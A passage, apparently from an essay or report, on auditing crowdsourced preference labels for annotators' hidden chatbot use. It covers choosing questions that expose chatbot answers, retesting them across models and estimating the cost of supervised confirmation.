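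Suitable audit questions are hard to find because they must be easy for a careful person and hard for a chatbot, and fewer questions meet both conditions as chatbots improve. The comparisons in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues' AI judge missed errors are unsuitable because people found them too difficult as well. Differences of taste, such as a chatbot's preference for long answers, may be easier to find, but questions about taste also penalise careful people who agree with the chatbot.

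Annotators also use different chatbots, and a question that exposes the use of one may not expose the use of another. The buyer would have to test each question on several models, retest it when new versions come out, and replace questions that annotators have shared online. Some apparent disagreements will be flukes, so the buyer should confirm them with a new group of people.

That group needs supervision, or its answers may be copies too. At the earlier price of $13–16 per supervised comparison, having ten people judge each of 200 questions would cost $26,000–32,000, or about 6% of a $500,000 labelling contract. This excludes the cost of candidates that prove unsuitable.
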